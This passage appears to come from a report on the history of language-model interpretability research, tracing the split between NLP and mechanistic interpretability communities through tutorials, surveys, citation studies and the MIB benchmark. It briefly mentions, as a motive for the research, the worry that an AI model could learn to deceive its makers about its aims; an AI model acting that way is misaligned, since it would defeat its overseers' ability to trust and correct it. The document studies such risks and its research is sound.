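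Gehrmann, who taught visualisation, showed that pictures can mislead by asking the audience to count the circles in one and then giving the correct answer, 17. One of his examples was LSTMVis, a tool he had helped to build. The user selects a phrase, such as a noun phrase, and the program finds the neurons whose activation stays above a threshold throughout it. If the same neurons respond to other noun phrases, the user can hypothesise that they track noun phrases, but still needs to test this with a probe or a challenge set.

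The tutorial also included interventions, but only at the end of the part on probes, as a possible remedy for the weaknesses of probes. In one study, Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues changed individual neurons in a translation model, moving each towards its average value for a different tense. This changed the translation from past to present 67% of the time, but similar attempts to change gender or number worked only 20% to 30% of the time. In another study, Jesse Vig, Gehrmann, Belinkov and others compared how likely a model was to continue "the nurse said that" and "the man said that" with "she", then measured how much of the difference passed through each neuron and attention head.

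The instructors were therefore teaching causal methods in NLP by July 2020, four months after the Circuits thread began. They ended by asking whether probes could become "more causal".

### When circuits entered the syllabus

The next tutorial, *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models* (Wallace, Gardner and Singh, EMNLP, November 2020), taught ways to explain a model's answer to one particular input. Saliency maps highlight the words that mattered most, input perturbations show what happens when a word is changed or removed, and influence functions trace an answer back to training examples. The tutorial only mentioned probing, as one of the alternatives. Its list of open problems began with evaluation, because there is no known correct explanation to check a method against.

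Sajjad, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) planned a tutorial, *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models*, for NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, with 90 minutes on individual neurons and 60 on "causation analysis". By causation they mostly meant attribution, which gives each input word or neuron a score for its contribution to a prediction. One of their methods, Integrated Gradients, calculates these scores from gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to very small changes. Mueller and colleagues later classified gradient-based methods as not causal, because such methods don't directly establish what would happen if a component had a different value.

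By March 2024, circuits were being taught in a tutorial at the European conference of the ACL. Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) presented the tutorial, *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, as a follow-up to those of 2020 and 2021, the only similar ACL tutorials they knew of. They argued that general-purpose methods such as probing and attribution often disagree with one another, and that methods made for transformers are more promising. Two of the six half-hour sessions were on mechanistic interpretability, one a lecture on the residual stream, circuits and causal interventions, and the other a practical class. Two more covered methods for measuring how much each word's vector draws on the other words.

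The reading for the mechanistic lecture came from both communities. It included the Circuits thread and Neel Nanda's post on attribution patching, as well as the study by Vig and colleagues and Atticus Geiger's research on matching networks to algorithms. Students could also read about the meaning of individual components in a paper by Mor Geva and colleagues on feed-forward layers as memories and a 2020 online post on the "logit lens", which converts a vector from the middle of the model into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Three of the five instructors had helped to organise BlackboxNLP. The instructors came from Tilburg and Amsterdam, so Israeli researchers contributed to this tutorial only through their papers.

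The NAACL tutorial of the same year went into more detail on some mechanistic methods. Wiegreffe (2024), in *Explanation in the Era of LLMs*, covered sparse autoencoders, activation patching, circuits and causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simple algorithm. In one worked example, a model gave the correct name a probability of 0.9, which fell to 0.01 when the input was corrupted. Restoring one internal state from the first run in the corrupted run raised the probability to 0.2, recovering 0.19 of the 0.89 lost, or about 21%.

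Wiegreffe pointed out that nobody can test all combinations of states. She used the strict definition of mechanistic interpretability but told the audience that most people did not. She listed a "lack of standardized evaluation & benchmarks" among the drawbacks of the research and ended with two open questions, one of which was how to unify the work of different communities. The instructors of the 2020 tutorial had made much the same complaint before most of these methods existed.

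Mechanistic interpretability has since reached general machine learning conferences and other fields. *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* (Yao and Rai, 2025) covered the field's history and evaluation methods as well as its techniques. In *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability*, presented at ECIR, a conference on search technology, Chen, Heuss and Eickhoff (2026) wrote that the area had advanced rapidly in NLP but search researchers had hardly explored it. The division between the NLP and mechanistic communities apparently matters less to people who come to the subject from outside.

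The 2025 NeurIPS tutorial *Explain AI Models* divides interpretability by what an explanation refers to: features of the input (explainable AI), training examples (data-centric AI) or components of the model (mechanistic interpretability). According to the tutorial's description, the three differ "primarily in their perspectives rather than techniques". The scheme does not split researchers who study components into two communities.

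### The mediator framework

Several surveys of the newer research appeared from 2024 on. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* compares itself with six others, five of which it describes as organised by technique. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller and colleagues instead organised the subject by the parts of a model that researchers study and the ways they search for the important ones. Belinkov is the last of that paper's 13 authors and the only one at an Israeli university.

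A mediator is something that lies between a cause and its effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is a mediator. In a language model the cause is the input, the effect is the output, and any part in between can be a mediator. To measure its importance, researchers compare a normal run with one in which they force the mediator to take another value. The difference is called the indirect effect:

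IE = m(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − m(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

Here *x* is the input, *z* is the mediator, *z*₁ is its normal value, *z*₂ is the value the researcher imposes, and *m* is whatever output the researcher measures, such as the probability of "Mary" in the sentence about Mary, John and the apple. If that probability is 0.7 in the normal run and 0.4 after the researcher replaces the output of one attention head, the head's indirect effect is 0.3.

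Mueller and colleagues compare mediators of very different sizes.

| Mediator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, or its attention or feed-forward part | There are few to test, which makes it a good starting point | It contains so much information that the result explains little |
| Attention head | Heads are easy to list and handle relations between words | Most have several roles, and other heads may compensate for a missing one |
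| Single neuron | It is small and easy to test | It often responds to unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | It can capture a concept that several neurons share | A layer of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets |
| Direction or subspace, made of weighted combinations of neurons | It often matches a single concept | There are infinitely many, so finding one usually requires training another model |
| Non-linear feature | It can capture patterns such as the circle of weekdays | Researchers have studied few of them |

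The type of mediator determines how researchers search for it. They can test heads or neurons one at a time, although each needs a separate run. They cannot test directions one at a time, so they use training to find them. This training can be unsupervised, or it can be supervised with labelled examples or a hypothesis about the algorithm.

This gives older and newer methods a common description. A probe is a supervised search for directions, and a sparse autoencoder is an unsupervised one. Both find correlations, so researchers still have to intervene on a direction to learn whether the model uses it. The formula also covers the different kinds of patching, which differ only in whether *z*₂ comes from a counterfactual input, is an average over many inputs or is set to zero. A paper that states *z*, *z*₂ and m is much less ambiguous than one that only reports "activation patching".

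The framework also uses "mechanism" in the strict causal sense, although the survey acknowledges that much mechanistic research does not. The survey's history of the field begins in 1986, when David Rumelhart and colleagues published the training method that neural networks still use and examined what individual parts of their small networks had learned. It dates the wide popularity of causal methods to the 2020 study by Vig and colleagues. Belinkov co-wrote that study, so this is partly an author's view of his own work, but the date agrees with the tutorials.

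The indirect effect can make a head that matters in normal use appear unimportant, because some other heads take over when a researcher disables it. The framework also leaves open which measure m to use and which mediator is best. Mueller and colleagues call for standardised evaluations to decide such questions.

The survey's 2024 preprint was subtitled *A History, Survey, and Theoretical Grounding of Causal Interpretability*. When Mueller and colleagues published the final version in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026, the subtitle referred instead to "Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP". The new subtitle used the newer community's name, although the journal belongs to the older community and the article kept a definition that much of the newer community does not follow.

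### The mechanistic community's guides

Guides from the mechanistic community tend to start from current models and tools. According to *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines*, a reader can get up to speed with practical research on transformers "in just one weekend". Readers need to understand the residual stream, attention layers, feed-forward blocks and the scores from which a model calculates its predictions, but they don't need linguistics. A neuroscientist wrote *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* partly for people who work on AI policy, hoping that their interest would help AI safety.

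The contrast with NLP teaching was sharper in 2020 than it is now. Mohebbi and colleagues also required no linguistics, only familiarity with transformers and common programming tools, and they taught the same view of the residual stream. Students on both sides can now learn much of the same basic vocabulary.

Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that many mechanistic reading lists start in 2021 or 2022, after the work on random baselines and control tasks. Newcomers who rely on these lists may not learn the cautions from that earlier work. Those controls were made for probes, but other trained tools can have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is also a trained network, so its features could reflect the autoencoder as well as the model being studied.

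Slides and reading lists record what instructors presented, but not whether researchers followed their advice in later experiments. On probing, at least, practice seems to have lagged behind the teaching. Belinkov and Glass asked for causal evidence in 2018, and the ACL tutorial repeated the point in 2020. Yet in their 2024 preprint, Mueller and colleagues observed that many probing papers had not checked whether the model used what the probe found.

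## What researchers, citation counts and a questionnaire say about the divide

Two papers presented in Miami in November 2024 help show what researchers in the two communities thought of each other and how widely people used their findings, which workshop programmes and reading lists don't record. One is a history of the split by two people who lived through it, and the other combines a large count of citations with a questionnaire.

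*Mechanistic?* is a history that Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote from the NLP side. Both had helped organise BlackboxNLP in 2022, and the workshop published the paper. They discussed it with people from both communities, including Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", Neel Nanda, Belinkov, Elazar and Pinter.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it identifies the causal mechanisms by which some of a model's internal states produce others and eventually the output. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's activations or weights counts, even if the researchers don't intervene on them. The narrow cultural sense covers research by members of the mechanistic community, whatever their methods. The broad cultural sense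 covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Whether a particular study counts as mechanistic therefore depends on which sense the speaker has in mind.

| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP researchers trace a gender bias through a model by changing its neurons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NLP researchers train a probe but make no interventions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
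| A mechanistic researcher describes the features of a sparse autoencoder without changing them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NLP researchers test a model's grammar with pairs of sentences | No | No | No | Yes |

The first row describes the 2020 study by Jesse Vig and colleagues. It meets the narrow technical definition but not the narrow cultural one, because its authors came from outside the community that the cultural definition covers. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote on social media in 2024 that the difference seemed to be mainly "the authors' social network".

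### How the communities came apart

Olah introduced the term to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, then the usual way to explain an image model's decisions. Several studies had cast doubt on these maps, and Olah recalled that a senior colleague at Google Brain had dismissed all interpretability research because of them. He hoped a new name would persuade such sceptics to reconsider.

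The distinction made sense in computer vision, which dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra had found that ICML 2020 papers citing the main computer vision conference outnumbered those citing any ACL conference by more than three to one. NLP researchers had mostly used probes, attention patterns, the geometry of vectors and experiments on neurons, and had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps. When the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field that was already pursuing similar goals with similar methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting confusion a historical accident.

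The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" also drifted. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic defined it as an attempt to reverse engineer a transformer, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They stated a goal but not which methods were acceptable. Reverse engineering a network starts with looking inside it, and people gradually applied the term to any research that involved looking inside a network.

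Many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. The MATS training programme became one of their main routes into the field. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops and on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. According to a timeline in Saphra and Wiegreffe's slides, the first self-described mechanistic paper at a conference appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community was growing, and its members may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

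Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that culture divides the communities more than method does. The conclusion is partly circular, because they sorted papers by the lead authors' background and networks, which guarantees that the resulting communities differ socially.

Their comparison of methods is better evidence. NLP researchers used to do arithmetic with word vectors, and mechanistic researchers now add vectors to a model's activations to steer its behaviour. Both groups tried to assign concepts to single neurons and found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Both have also argued about whether a correlation between an activation and a concept is evidence of causation.

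Nanda's popular 2022 guide shows how hard it is to separate the communities by technique. He classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a paper on editing facts in language models, but he classed the paper itself as non-mechanistic. Belinkov was one of its four authors. Vig's team and Atticus Geiger's team had both used the technique two years earlier.

The two groups still differ in some of their interests. NLP researchers are more likely to analyse models using linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple computing machines. Mechanistic researchers are more likely to study circuits and how abilities form during training, and they often take up Anthropic's latest work. For example, its 2023 results with sparse autoencoders led to a rush of follow-up papers.

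### The complaint about earlier work

When mechanistic researchers began to publish at conferences, several NLP researchers complained publicly that the mechanistic work ignored earlier research. In 2023 Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others as important, but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the neglected work included direct precedents and better baselines.

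Shauli Ravfogel, who had worked with Elazar and Goldberg on removing properties from a model's vectors, made a similar complaint about a blog post. He wrote that other researchers had already published many of its claims and that omitting such earlier work was "not atypical". Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the division leads to duplicated research and keeps knowledge from spreading. Researchers who reinvent probes may not only fail to credit earlier work but also leave out the controls that earlier researchers developed.

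Their evidence for the complaint is anecdotal, since they quote six such posts and did not count how often mechanistic papers cite NLP research. People also tend to post about the cases that annoy them most, which may not be typical. Still, the guide that credited activation patching to the wrong paper is one documented case, and many newcomers learned the subject from it.

### The mechanistic researchers' reasons

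Nanda had worked at Anthropic, was producing resources to help build the field, and was about to join DeepMind when he gave an interview to AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. He called the definition of mechanistic interpretability "annoyingly fuzzy", but his standard was demanding. He wanted to know the algorithms that a trained network runs, from the input through each intermediate result to the output, even if understanding a single model took a lot of time and effort. In his 2022 guide, he also avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its "culture" and "research taste".

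Nanda's standard follows from his reasons for doing the research. He expected programs to match or exceed human intelligence, and thought it might be hard to tell whether such a program shared its makers' aims or had learned to deceive them. He most wanted to examine one particular system and find out. Knowing that a model's middle layers contain information about tense is not enough for that. He also said that he found the research fun, and warned that basic science can suffer from being too goal-directed.

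Safety concerns also gave some researchers a reason not to publish. Understanding networks better may help people build more powerful ones, which Nanda called his strongest guess at how his work might do harm. He gave the example of a new network design that its creators had compared with induction heads, which Anthropic researchers had described. Induction heads may have inspired the design. He was very concerned about publishing anything that could improve the most advanced models, but less worried about studies of small models, specific circuits and general techniques. Others in the AI safety community argued against publishing such research at all.

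Peer review also took effort. In 2023 Nanda wrote that he was rewriting a study to suit "academic interests and language" before submitting it, and hoped this would interest more academics. Researchers could avoid that work by posting on blogs and forums, but this made introductory material harder for newcomers to find. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review from the mechanistic side, noted that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists.

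These reasons explain why mechanistic researchers built their own channels, but not why a peer-reviewed paper would leave out earlier research on the same question, which was the NLP researchers' complaint.

### Invitations and obstacles

In 2023 Belinkov asked mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit their work to ACL venues. He pointed out that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years and that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track. He encouraged them to come even if they disagreed with other approaches, because he said attending the same conferences would help the community grow.

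That December, the organisers of BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide. They scheduled an hour for it, after the workshop's closing remarks. Nanda conceded in the discussion that his community's new interest in peer-reviewed conferences had not extended to specialised NLP venues.

Saphra and Wiegreffe judged a year later that ACL and BlackboxNLP had struggled to engage the mechanistic community. They wrote in their slides that its members "rarely attend" these meetings, "despite outreach". The community was not entirely absent from the 2023 programme, where Nanda's paper on the Othello network had one of the eight slots for talks by authors. Two of the short abstracts also used the community's vocabulary in their titles, one about "backtracking circuits" and the other about a tool for "mechanistically interpreting" attention heads. But a title doesn't show which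 community its authors belong to, and these are only a few items in a long programme.

NLP researchers also went to the mechanistic community's meetings. David Bau gave the first talk at ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* in July 2024. The papers there included one by Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov and another by Aaron Mueller, who helped to organise BlackboxNLP the same year. By 2024 the two groups were meeting, but often at machine learning conferences.

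Until 2024, ACL conferences barred authors from posting or promoting a non-anonymous version of a paper from a month before the submission deadline until the decision. This was a serious drawback for people used to sharing results immediately. Michael Saxon complained that many people studying language models ignored ACL papers, and he partly blamed such rules. He thought they put junior NLP researchers at a disadvantage, because their peers at machine learning conferences could publicise new work freely.

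Funding, however, gave NLP researchers a reason to call their work mechanistic. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research. The subject also interested students. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked people who had not yet started a doctorate which area excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability.

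The spread of the label is therefore weak evidence of a common vocabulary, because an NLP researcher can adopt it to attract students or funding without changing how they use any other term. Saphra and Wiegreffe worry that the label makes the field look united while it is still divided. They also note that some people concerned about catastrophic AI risk doubt the value of the research, so the funding may not last.

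### What the citation counts show

Critics of interpretability often say that it has little influence on how people build language systems. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this claim for NLP in *From Insights to Actions*. They defined interpretability broadly, as all research that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside, including studies of a model's behaviour that never look at its activations.

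The citation analysis covers the 9,248 papers from ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, plus every paper that they cite or that cites them in Semantic Scholar, an online database of research papers. Together these form a network of 185,384 papers joined by 786,376 citations.

Next they had to identify which papers were about interpretability. Authors who submit to ACL or EMNLP choose a subject track, so the conferences' records supplied labels for the starting set. For all the other papers, Mosbach and colleagues trained a program to predict the track from the title and abstract, and included BlackboxNLP papers in its training data as further examples of interpretability research.

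In a test on 556 papers that two of the authors had labelled by hand, the program found only 42% of the interpretability papers, though every paper it marked as interpretability was correct. The authors also report an accuracy of 87.8%, which doesn't fit these results. They count 506 of the papers as being on other subjects, so a program with no false alarms would have been right at least 91% of the time. Because the program missed so many papers, the results probably understate how often interpretability papers cite one another and are more reliable where Mosbach and colleagues could check them against the conferences' own labels.

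The interpretability track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout that period. Some of the growth in interpretability work outside BlackboxNLP was therefore at the main conferences. But the increase may partly reflect how papers were classified, because the 2023 count includes a new track on language modelling and analysis.

To compare citations, they calculated the chance that a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. This keeps a few very famous papers from distorting the comparison, as they would an average. For example, a 2023 interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper from the same year. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year.

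Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Among papers with known labels, only 846 of the 2,283 citations, or 37%, came from other interpretability papers. Other tracks also received many citations from outside, however, and interpretability was roughly in the middle of the range. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models but only 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis (detecting opinions in text).

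Betweenness centrality measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. Papers that connect separate areas tend to score highly. The interpretability track had the second-highest typical score, after the large language models track.

Because a citation may be only a passing mention, Mosbach and colleagues also looked at citations that Semantic Scholar rates as highly influential. They examined 456 papers on other subjects that had drawn heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and found that over a third proposed new methods. This contradicts the claim that interpretability never helps anyone build anything. But some of the influence came from research on models' behaviour. For instance, several new methods for reducing bias relied on datasets that test models for stereotypes. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, 28 had no highly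 influential citation to interpretability research.

The study provides good evidence that interpretability research matters within NLP. It can't show whether the two communities have moved closer together, because it puts all interpretability research in one category. Its starting set also leaves out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences, LessWrong and Anthropic's online articles, where most mechanistic research appeared. The results could look much the same even if no mechanistic researcher had ever cited an NLP paper. Measuring convergence would require labeling papers by community, including the omitted venues, and checking whether citations between the groups rose more over time than each group's growth would predict.

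### What the questionnaire shows

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024. They advertised the survey through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts. About 61% of respondents did not work on interpretability. Doctoral students were the largest group, at 41%. Only five respondents were full professors, and only one was an NLP practitioner outside research.

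Of the 138 survey respondents, 133 considered interpretability research important. Most thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without it over the previous five years, but few thought progress would have been impossible. Among those who worked on other subjects, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can do. People who disliked interpretability research may have ignored the survey, so these figures are probably too favourable.

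Respondents rated interpretability as most useful for research on bias and reasoning, and least useful for engineering large language models, for which 31% called it unimportant. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, gave it less credit for progress in NLP than others did.

The answers reveal little about the divide. One question asked how often people used concepts from interpretability research, and its examples were probing, the residual stream, induction heads, causal interventions and feed-forward layers as memories. These come from both communities, so someone who used only probes could give the same answer as someone who used only induction heads. The papers that respondents named as influences are slightly more informative. Of the 29 named by more than one person, about seven dealt with probing and five with mechanistic interpretability, so at least some NLP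 researchers were reading both kinds of research.

The last part of the survey asked what was missing from interpretability research. A quarter of the answers mentioned the lack of a big picture or a unified understanding. The next most common complaints were that the research was not useful in practice, did not improve models and did not lead to clear actions. One in ten mentioned the lack of agreement on which methods are reliable, and therefore on how to evaluate the research.

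These percentages come from only 42 answers to this question, so about ten people asked for unification and about four raised the problem of reliable methods. The organisers of the first BlackboxNLP had raised the same problem after the 2018 workshop, though. Mosbach and colleagues made standardised, robust methods one of their four recommendations. Another was to make the research more actionable, which was also the aim of the ICML workshop that two of them helped to organise the following year.

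### Signs of change since 2024

Calderon and Reichart (2025), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, used a language model to classify thousands of interpretability papers from the past decade across several research fields. They found that researchers outside NLP rarely use explanations of a model's internal components. The study compares research fields and types of user and, like the citation study, doesn't separate the two communities. But it suggests that the audience for either community's research on components was still small.

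Some papers now have authors from both sides of the divide. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues set out the field's open problems in a paper. Its authors included Nanda, researchers from Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Bau and Geiger, who had both taken part in BlackboxNLP. People from different circles could therefore agree on what remained to be done, although that is easier than agreeing on how to score that work.

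Nanda's views have also changed. He told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", the NLP community's long-standing method, which he described as simple and boring but effective. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained that his team had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole models. It now preferred research on current models that it could check against measurable tasks related to safety.

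This brings one influential group closer to the NLP community's methods and to its habit of testing ideas on measurable tasks. People in AI safety circles also increasingly use "mech interp" for any research that looks inside a model, and add "ambitious" when they mean the original goal of full reverse engineering. Publishing habits have changed less. Nanda announced his team's new direction in two blog posts the day before the talk.

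## How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark was built

Researchers had been asking for common tests of interpretability methods since the first BlackboxNLP. Mueller and colleagues released MIB in April 2025 and presented it at ICML that July. They wanted to know how to tell whether a new method really improved on earlier ones.

This was hard because researchers usually tried a new method on only one or two tasks and models, often with their own test. Such a test can show that a method works in one setting, but not how well it would work on a new task.

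MIB compares methods while holding everything else constant. It has two tracks because Mueller and colleagues think most methods do one or both of two jobs. The circuit localisation track covers finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The causal variable localisation track covers finding where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the carry in an addition.

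### Authors, advisers and funders

The official record lists Mueller and colleagues as a team of 23. Seven of them list the Technion as their affiliation in the published paper: Arad, Haklay, Nikankin, Orgad, Reusch, Martin Tutek and Belinkov. No other author lists an Israeli university. The project's website shows eight Technion authors because it lists Aaron Mueller under both Northeastern and the Technion, but by publication Mueller was at Boston University.

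The published paper lists Mueller and Geiger first, as equal contributors, with Wiegreffe third and Belinkov last. All four had organised BlackboxNLP or published there, so people with ties to NLP held the most prominent places on the list. The team also included people with closer ties to AI safety, such as Iván Arcuschin and Rohan Gupta, who had helped to build an earlier benchmark of small transformers with known circuits and had grants from AI Safety Support.

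Mueller and colleagues thank Neel Nanda, Sandro Pezzelle, Christopher Potts and Tamar Rott Shaham for early feedback and ideas. Each of the four had already written a paper with at least one member of the team. Nanda's involvement shows that a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher knew about the project and helped to shape it, but not that his community adopted the result.

The funding also came from both AI safety funders and other sources. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety research, gave grants to Belinkov, Geiger, David Bau and Nikhil Prakash, and an OpenAI programme for safety research supported Michael Hanna. Belinkov also had a grant from the European Research Council, a fellowship from the Azrieli Foundation and a gift from Google. Fellowships from Apple, the Zuckerman STEM Leadership Program and others paid for students and postdocs.

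Some of the benchmark's authors had invented methods that it compares. Hanna and Belinkov had proposed a more accurate form of attribution patching, and Geiger had led the work on distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in a vector that best match a causal variable. Other researchers can rerun the comparison because the code and most of the data are public, but the authors chose the tasks and scores.

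### The tasks

Four tasks appear in both tracks. A fifth, RAVEL, appears only in the causal variable track, and the MIB paper's count of four tasks excludes it.

| Task | Example | Answer | Training examples | Private test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is" | 91 | 34,400 for addition, 17,400 for subtraction | 1,000 for each |
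| Multiple-choice questions | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with gray, black, white and brown as options A to D | D | 110 | 50 |
| ARC science questions | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with its parents as option D | D | 2,251 easy, 1,119 challenging | 1,188 easy, 586 challenging |
| RAVEL | "Paris is on the continent of" | Europe | 100,000 | None listed, only a single test set of 1,000 |

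Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task, in a 2023 study of GPT-2 Small. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues generated new sentences from 43 templates and lists of names, places and objects. They divided the templates and lists among the training, validation and test sets without overlap, so a method can't do well on the test set just by finding components that respond to particular names.

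The arithmetic task is to add or subtract numbers of up to two digits. Each pair of numbers appears in six wordings, from "27 + 64 =" to a full question, because a component that matters for only one wording probably has little to do with arithmetic.

The multiple-choice questions contain their own answers. For example, the prompt states that a box is brown, so the model needs no outside knowledge and only has to match the colour to a letter. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) has the same format but uses school science questions, which require some knowledge of science. Researchers can therefore compare how a model selects an option when the prompt states the answer and when the model has to work it out.

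RAVEL tests whether a method can separate several facts about one thing, such as the country, continent and language of Paris. If a researcher changes the part of the model's vector that supposedly represents Paris's country to match Tokyo's, the model should give Japan as the country but still give French as the language. A method that replaces the whole vector would change all three facts and fail.

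Mueller and colleagues deliberately chose two tasks that researchers already knew well, indirect object identification and arithmetic, and two that were less familiar. New results on the familiar tasks can be checked against old ones, and the team treats its recovery of known findings as a sanity check. But years of work on the same sentences may have produced methods that suit those sentences and little else. If a method also does well on unfamiliar tasks, its earlier success is more likely to be real.

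ARC is the only one of MIB's four tasks that was entirely new to mechanistic research. The MIB paper says that nobody had studied the two newer tasks in this way, but on the same page it cites three earlier studies of how models answer multiple-choice questions. Wiegreffe and Belinkov co-wrote one of them, and MIB's multiple-choice questions are an expanded version of that study's dataset.

### Four language models and one with a known circuit

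Mueller and colleagues chose four publicly downloadable language models of different sizes from different developers. The table gives the percentage of public test examples that each model answered correctly when it wrote the most likely next word or number.

| Model | Parameters | Indirect objects | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC, easy | ARC, challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
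| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 92 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 99 | 100 | 37 | 29 | 73 | 58 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 83 | 100 | 65 | 43 | 79 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 71 | 92 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 79 |

The largest model, Llama, has the lowest score on indirect objects. But when the authors compared only the probabilities of the two names, all four models gave the right one the higher probability every time, so Llama's mistakes were words other than the two names.

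It makes little sense to look for the mechanism behind a skill that a model doesn't have. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for including a model on a task as at least 75% accuracy. The model-task pairs in the circuit track fit this rule if, for tasks with listed answers, accuracy means choosing the best one. By the scores in the table, Llama would have failed the rule on the indirect object task.

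The circuit track reports results for 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task and the two parts of ARC as two. It covers all five tasks for Llama but only one for GPT-2 Small. The arithmetic results come from Llama alone, partly because Qwen and Gemma split numbers into separate digits. Models can be compared on only three of the five tasks.

The causal variable track is less strict. It includes addition for Gemma, which got 65% right, and RAVEL for Gemma and Llama, which scored about 70% and 67%. In this track, the authors discard every example the model gets wrong.

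The paper's abstract mentions five models, although its main text lists four. According to the project website, the fifth is an InterpBench model that Mueller and colleagues added for the circuit track. They trained this tiny transformer, which has six layers and four attention heads per layer, to solve the indirect object task with a circuit they had specified in advance. Training took 70 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Researchers can use this model to check directly whether a method found the right connections, whereas in an ordinary model the true circuit is unknown and they can only test how well a proposed one behaves.

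### Counterfactual inputs

Both tracks rely on activation patching with counterfactual inputs. Because the counterfactual largely defines the task, MIB supplies the counterfactuals along with the examples. Every method that uses them therefore has to explain the same difference between each pair of inputs.

Mueller and colleagues provide several counterfactual inputs for each example. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is", one counterfactual uses a random pair of numbers, such as 42 and 29, which changes every digit in the two numbers. Another uses 21 and 60, which keeps both tens digits but removes the carry. A component that represents only a tens digit could look important with the random pair and irrelevant with 21 and 60.

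Each indirect object sentence has eight counterfactuals. In a sentence where John gives an apple to Mary, the right answer is Mary. If the two names swap places in the first half of the sentence, the answer is still Mary, but John's position has changed. If Mary becomes the giver, the answer changes to John. If a third person gives the apple, there is no single right answer. The circuit track uses only the version in which Mary is the giver, while the causal variable track combines the two swaps to separate a name from its position.

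For multiple-choice questions, the counterfactuals can move the correct option, replace the letters A to D with other letters, or do both. This separates the position of the answer from its label. Some of these changes also lowered the models' accuracy. When random letters replaced A to D, Qwen's accuracy fell from 100% to 52% on the colour questions and from 73% to 26% on the easy ARC questions. When a model fails on the counterfactual, its activations are a poor source of replacements, which is another reason to discard wrong answers.

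A fixed set of counterfactuals makes scores comparable, but the scores still depend on which counterfactuals are used. A method that ranks first with one kind might not rank first with another, and the circuit track's main results use only one kind for each task.

### Test sets and leaderboards

The training, validation and public test sets are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Researchers can develop a method on the training set, adjust its settings on the validation set and try it on the public test set as often as they like. The organisers keep the private test set and use it to determine the official ranking.

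Researchers submit what their method found, and the organisers run the tests to score it. In the circuit track, researchers upload either an importance score for every component or connection, or nine circuits of different sizes, none with more than half of the model's connections. In the causal variable track, they upload a featurizer, an invertible function that turns an activation vector into new features, together with code that picks the words to apply it to.

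A private test set can still leak information if a team submits many slightly different versions of a method and keeps the one with the best score. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) limited each participant to two submissions a week. The private test set includes only 50 multiple-choice questions about colours, so a small difference between two methods on these questions may be due to chance.

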